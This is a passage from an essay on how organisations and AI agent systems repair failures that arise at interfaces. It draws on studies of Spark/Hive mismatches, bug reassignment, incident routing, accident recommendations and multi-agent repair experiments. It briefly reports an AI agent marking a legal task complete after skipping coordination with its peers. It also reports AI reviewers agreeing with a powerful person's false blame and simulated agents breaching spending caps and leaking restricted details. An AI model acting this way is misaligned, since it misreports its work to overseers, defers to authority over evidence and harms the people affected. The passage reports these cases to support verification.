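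Open-source projects keep fuller public records. From these, Tang and colleagues collected 120 such failures among seven systems that companies often run together, including Spark, which analyses data, and Hive, which organises it into tables. Configuration and monitoring accounted for 39 of the failures, and the control of jobs and resources for 20. The other 61 involved data:

| Mismatch | Failures |
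|---|---|
| One system makes a wrong assumption about how the other handles data | 18 |
| One system doesn't support an operation that the other expects | 15 |
| The systems treat the same value as different types | 12 |
| The systems follow different unwritten conventions | 9 |
| The systems interpret an undefined value differently | 7 |

Developers repaired 115 of the 120 failures by changing code. The sample includes only issues that the projects had already marked as resolved, so it is more useful for showing what kind of repair people choose than for estimating a repair rate. In 69 cases, developers changed the code that handles the interaction. In the other 46 (40%), they added a check or better error handling and left the interaction alone. For example, the storage system HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, and Spark jobs failed because Spark rejected negative sizes. Spark's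 developers changed Spark to accept −1, but other programs that read the same files may still fail in the same way.

In all but one of the 115 cases, the side that sends the requests made the repair. Tang and colleagues explain that this side has more reason to act, while the side that answers has to avoid breaking its other users' software. The furniture maker sends the requests in the hinge orders, so if the same pattern holds, it will install its own check on arrival dates, even if a change by the supplier would save the two companies more money.

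To see whether such mismatches persist, the researchers wrote 422 test values, about half of them deliberately invalid, through Spark or Hive and read them back through various interfaces of the two systems. They found 15 discrepancies. In one, Hive couldn't read valid decimal numbers that Spark had written. The researchers reported 13 of the discrepancies. Developers acknowledged nine and confirmed two of those as bugs. For the others, they replied that users could avoid the problem by changing their settings. Spark's query component alone has more than 350 settings, so each user would have a lot of work to do.

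Two companies that trade with each other should probably expect worse results. Of the 120 failures, 89 involved a crash or something similar, which people notice, whereas the late hinges look like completed orders in both logs. Open-source developers can also read the other project's code and propose a change to it, while the furniture maker can't do either with the supplier's agent.

### Bugs and incidents that move between teams

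Software bugs are often passed from one developer to another. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, a study of 450,000 bug reports from Eclipse and Mozilla, found that between 37% and 44% of bugs were reassigned at least once. In *Not My Bug!*, Guo and Zimmermann (2011) investigated why bugs are reassigned by analysing the bug database for Microsoft's Windows Vista and surveying experienced staff, 358 of whom replied.

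"Not My Bug!" and Other Reasons for Software Bug Report Reassignments found five main reasons for reassigning bug reports: people were looking for the root cause, didn't know who owned the component, had a poor report to work from, disagreed about the right fix, or wanted to balance the workload. Ownership and the choice of fix matter most for interfaces. One respondent described bugs that fell between the team for USB connections and the team for portable devices. Another said that when several places could fix a bug, "each place punts the fix to one of the other teams".

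In a typical dispute, one employee assigned a bug to a second, who passed it to a third an hour later. The next morning the third sent it back with the message "Dunno who gets this one, but it's not me". After another day of investigation, the second employee found a fourth, who fixed it in two weeks. Some teams apparently passed bugs back and forth to delay the work until somebody more important demanded a fix.

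But respondents to a follow-up survey considered only 17.6% of reassignments harmful on average. Among bugs that returned to an earlier recipient, developers were 11% more likely than average to fix those that went to a second person and straight back at the start, and 4% less likely to fix those that did so at the end. Respondents said that an early return usually brings missing information, whereas a late one often means that people are arguing about whether to fix the bug. By the same logic, the furniture maker should welcome a question from the supplier in the first week but worry about one in the sixth.

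These disputes took place inside one company, where a manager could end them. In Guo and Zimmermann's statistical model, the odds that a bug would change hands more than five times were about 40% lower if its reporter and first recipient had the same manager. Two companies have no manager in common, so their interface agreement needs to include the tie-breaker.

*Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) studied nine months of incidents involving the team that runs the physical network of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Incidents that went first to the wrong team took, on average, ten times as long to resolve as those that went directly to the right one. Misrouting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because hard incidents may be more likely to be misrouted. The paper acknowledges this, but it also found many unnecessary transfers.

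They estimate that perfect routing would have shortened medium-severity incidents by 47%, but the most severe by only 0.15%, because every team joins those from the start. Two companies could handle expensive failures the same way by bringing both engineers into one call on the first day, though this would be wasteful for a single late box of hinges.

Gao and colleagues also found that more teams get involved when none of them is responsible, which applies directly to interface failures. In one incident, a customer couldn't connect to shared files. Microsoft's teams ruled out storage, the network, the load balancer and the company's own firewalls before they discovered that the customer had misconfigured its own firewall. In 28 of the 200 rerouted incidents that the researchers examined in depth, the cause was a customer's error or excessive workload.

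The proposed solution is a program for each team, called a Scout, that uses the team's monitoring data to predict whether the team is responsible for an incident. The first one was highly accurate and could have saved time on 65% of the misrouted incidents. But Scouts might work badly for interface failures. If the furniture maker and the supplier each had one, both could correctly predict that their own company wasn't responsible for the late hinges. A useful version would also have to predict whether its team could prevent the failure.

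### Recommendations that lead nowhere

Accident investigators face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they usually can't make the changes they recommend. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could find a practical remedy. Most of the reasons were organisational, and fewer involved faulty thinking by investigators. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, and found that the stage of proposing remedies was comparatively short and generally lacked good support.

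An interface diagnosis has to end at something a party can change, but investigators may settle for whatever their own organisation can change. If the furniture maker investigated alone, it would find that its agent should have checked the arrival date, and it might never learn how the supplier's agent reads the field.

Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, followed what happened next on Sweden's railways. An independent board investigates accidents there and sends recommendations to the safety authority, which reports back after about six months. He classified the replies to 105 recommendations:

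| Position after about six months | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Action completed | 13 (12%) |
| Action started | 45 (43%) |
| Action planned but not started | 28 (27%) |
| No action: outside the recipient's role or mandate | 9 (9%) |
| No action: irrelevant or unnecessary | 10 (10%) |

The completion rate is low partly because some railway changes take years and were unfinished at the time of the replies. The refusals are more worrying. The safety authority told Cedergren that it couldn't impose requirements beyond its legal powers. The investigators deliberately kept many recommendations general. They saw their job as identifying problems, and left the authority and the train operators to find the best solution together.

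One investigation looked at carriages that rolled away because staff hadn't secured them and didn't know the location well. The board recommended that the authority make sure operators could tell whether their staff were competent. The authority replied that it always checked this, so nothing changed. Its officials complained that such reports didn't explain how the authority's own work had contributed to an incident.

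This resembles the situation of separate companies more closely than the studies of Microsoft do, because the board, the authority and the operators are different organisations. But the authority has a legal duty to consider each recommendation and report back, while a supplier of hinges has that duty only if it has agreed to it. The company that receives a joint finding should therefore confirm within a few days that it can make the change. Otherwise six months may pass before anyone learns that the finding went to the wrong company.

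### Repair experiments on AI agents

Research on AI agents has concentrated on diagnosis, though work on repair is catching up. An influential early study by Cemri and others (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures in teams of agents into 14 types and tried two kinds of repair, clearer roles and better coordination. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), these measures were not enough on their own. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better models won't be enough either, because a badly structured organisation can fail even if its members are capable.

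Categorizing a failure also doesn't show a developer what to change. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't use the 14 types to predict a system's most likely failures from its design alone.

Some newer methods intervene in a run that is going wrong. The study by Luan and colleagues, whose replay method reproduced failures more reliably, also compared ways to rescue its 536 failed runs. Restarting from scratch rescued 6.9% of them within three attempts. Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes, or having another agent criticise the result, did slightly worse. The best method watched for a suspicious step, rewound the run to it and gave a specific instruction, such as to resolve an error before continuing. It rescued 20.1% in a single attempt. The diagnosis clearly helped, because a single attempt at a random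 step without one rescued only 3.7%.

*AgentTether* (2026) reports higher repair rates on simpler cases. Its method diagnoses a failed attempt, gives the agent guidance for the next one and steps in if the agent drifts off course. On a set of banking tasks, it repaired 59% of the initial failures with one model and 65% with another. The paper leaves repairs to teams of agents for future work.

Both methods rescue a task without changing the agents or the connection between them, so the cause of the failure remains. They could get one order of hinges delivered on time, but the next order would need rescuing as well. That may be good enough if the failure is rare.

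The most relevant experiment does change the connection between agents. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026; not the DoVer team) built five simulated office workflows in which agents can each act reasonably and still together break one of the organisation's rules. In one workflow, several customer-service agents may each give a customer a small credit, but the company caps the total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. In another, an agent asked a specialist for information on behalf of someone who wasn't entitled to all of it, and that person received restricted details in 70 of 90 runs.

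The repair process has four stages:

1. An auditing agent reads the record of a failed run and states where the agents' interaction broke the rule, which steps prove it, what has to change and what a successful repair must achieve.
2. A repair agent edits the workflow. For the restricted information, it made the requester's permissions travel with the request.
3. A reviewing agent approves the change or sends it back. The five repairs needed ten rounds of review in total.
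4. The repaired workflow runs again, and the auditing agent checks the new records.

After the repairs, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in a workflow where an unapproved discount could reach the customer as an approved one. The drop from 44 failures in the 100 diagnosed runs exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had chosen those runs to include many failures. They also tested each repair in only 20 new runs, so even if none failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

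The audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 other findings, including 14 related risks and 14 operational failures. The repairs may not have caused these, because the auditing agent had also reported problems in 33 of the 56 original runs that lacked the target failure. But a workflow can pass the test for one failure and still have others.

When the auditing agent had to use the required format for its diagnoses, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that existed in the record, compared with only 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text. A citation to a real step doesn't prove a diagnosis correct, but it lets an engineer check it. Two companies could easily require the same format for their joint findings.

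It is unclear how much of this would work between companies, because the repair agent had an editable copy of the whole workflow, as a single owner would. In the hinge example, it would need access to both companies' systems. The experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that a good interface diagnosis can contain enough information for a repair, but no second owner had to agree to install it.

### Does a shared cause become nobody's problem?

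One objection to interface diagnoses is that they give everyone an excuse. If the connection failed, each company can accept the finding, keep its reputation and do nothing. The evidence on this is indirect, because none of these studies compares repairs after similar failures that were diagnosed differently.

Some of the evidence supports the complaint that interface diagnoses don't lead to repairs. Teams at Microsoft passed bugs back and forth when they couldn't agree on an owner, and the Swedish authority declined recommendations outside its mandate. When researchers reported mismatches between Spark and Hive, developers often replied that users could change their settings.

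But the open-source repairs suggest that people will act on a finding even when it identifies no culprit. Neither system was at fault by its own specification in any of the 120 failures, yet in 114 of them the side making the requests changed its code. That side was suffering from the failure and could edit its own software. Inaction seems more likely when the party that suffers can't make the change and the party that can has little reason to, which also follows from the arithmetic of shared losses. Attaching an owner and a deadline to the finding addresses that problem without blaming anyone.

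People who prefer to blame one component have a good practical argument, since it gives somebody a task on the first day. The trouble is that it may be the wrong task. In another of the simulated workflows by Ma and colleagues, AI reviewers had to explain an incident whose true cause was internal. If an intern blamed an outside vendor, the reviewers falsely agreed in 1.7% of runs. If a vice-president with power over them made the same claim, they agreed in 20%. A vendor that received such a report could spend weeks looking for a fault it didn't have, while the real cause stayed in place. (Making the reviewers check the evidence independently before publishing eliminated the false blame in 20 new runs.)

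A finding about one component can be accurate but too narrow. In the case of the files of size −1, both Spark's check and the practice of using an impossible size to mean "compressed" needed changing, but only the check was fixed.

Sometimes a change on one side is enough. Flink, a data-processing system, used to request computing capacity from a system called YARN every half second, on the assumption that YARN would answer in time. When YARN was slow, Flink repeated its unanswered requests and added new ones, until it had made more than 4,000. In May 2019, developers made the interval adjustable, and in early November they reduced the surplus requests. Later that month they dealt with the mismatch itself by rewriting the relevant part of Flink so that it no longer depended on an immediate answer.

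The companies should therefore diagnose the connection and assign the repair to one party. If the finding describes both sides of the connection, readers can tell whether changing one side removes the mismatch or only hides it from one user.

### How to tell that a repair is finished

A repair should pass five tests before the companies close the case.

1. *It has a named owner.* The record names one company and one person there who has confirmed that they can get the change made. "Both teams will look into it" doesn't count.

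2. *It has a dated change.* The record gives the date, the new version number and what changed, and says whether the change is a temporary workaround. Statements of intent don't count. In Sweden, the safety authority described practically every recommendation as "considered", whether or not it planned to act. Nor should the companies rely on an agent's own report that it has finished. In a run that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, the lead agent on a legal task contacted none of its four peers, decided that "no coordination is needed" and marked the work complete.

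3. *The connected pair passes a repeat test.* Both companies' actual agents run the original failed case again, along with ordinary cases that used to work. One success proves little. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each three times without changing anything. More than half of the repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

4. *The failure stays away in live use.* The party that sees the harm counts how often it recurs, and over how many orders. Every hinge order used to arrive late, so ten punctual deliveries are convincing. If only 5% of orders had gone wrong, ten good ones in a row would happen 60% of the time without any repair, and it would take 59 to bring that chance below 5%. A marketplace should also count the same mismatch between other pairs of traders, because a change for one pair may leave the rest exposed.

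5. *It passes again after either side updates its model.* Upgrades caused 52 of the 200 rerouted incidents that Gao and colleagues examined, including some by hardware vendors with their own schedules. The original failed case should therefore stay in the joint test set permanently.

If the failure returns, the companies should reopen the old case and keep its history. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) suggests that a high number of reopened bugs may be a sign of unstable software. An interface owner can count its reopened cases to check its work. If it closes 20 cases in a year and has to reopen eight, it is probably closing them too early or fixing symptoms rather than causes.
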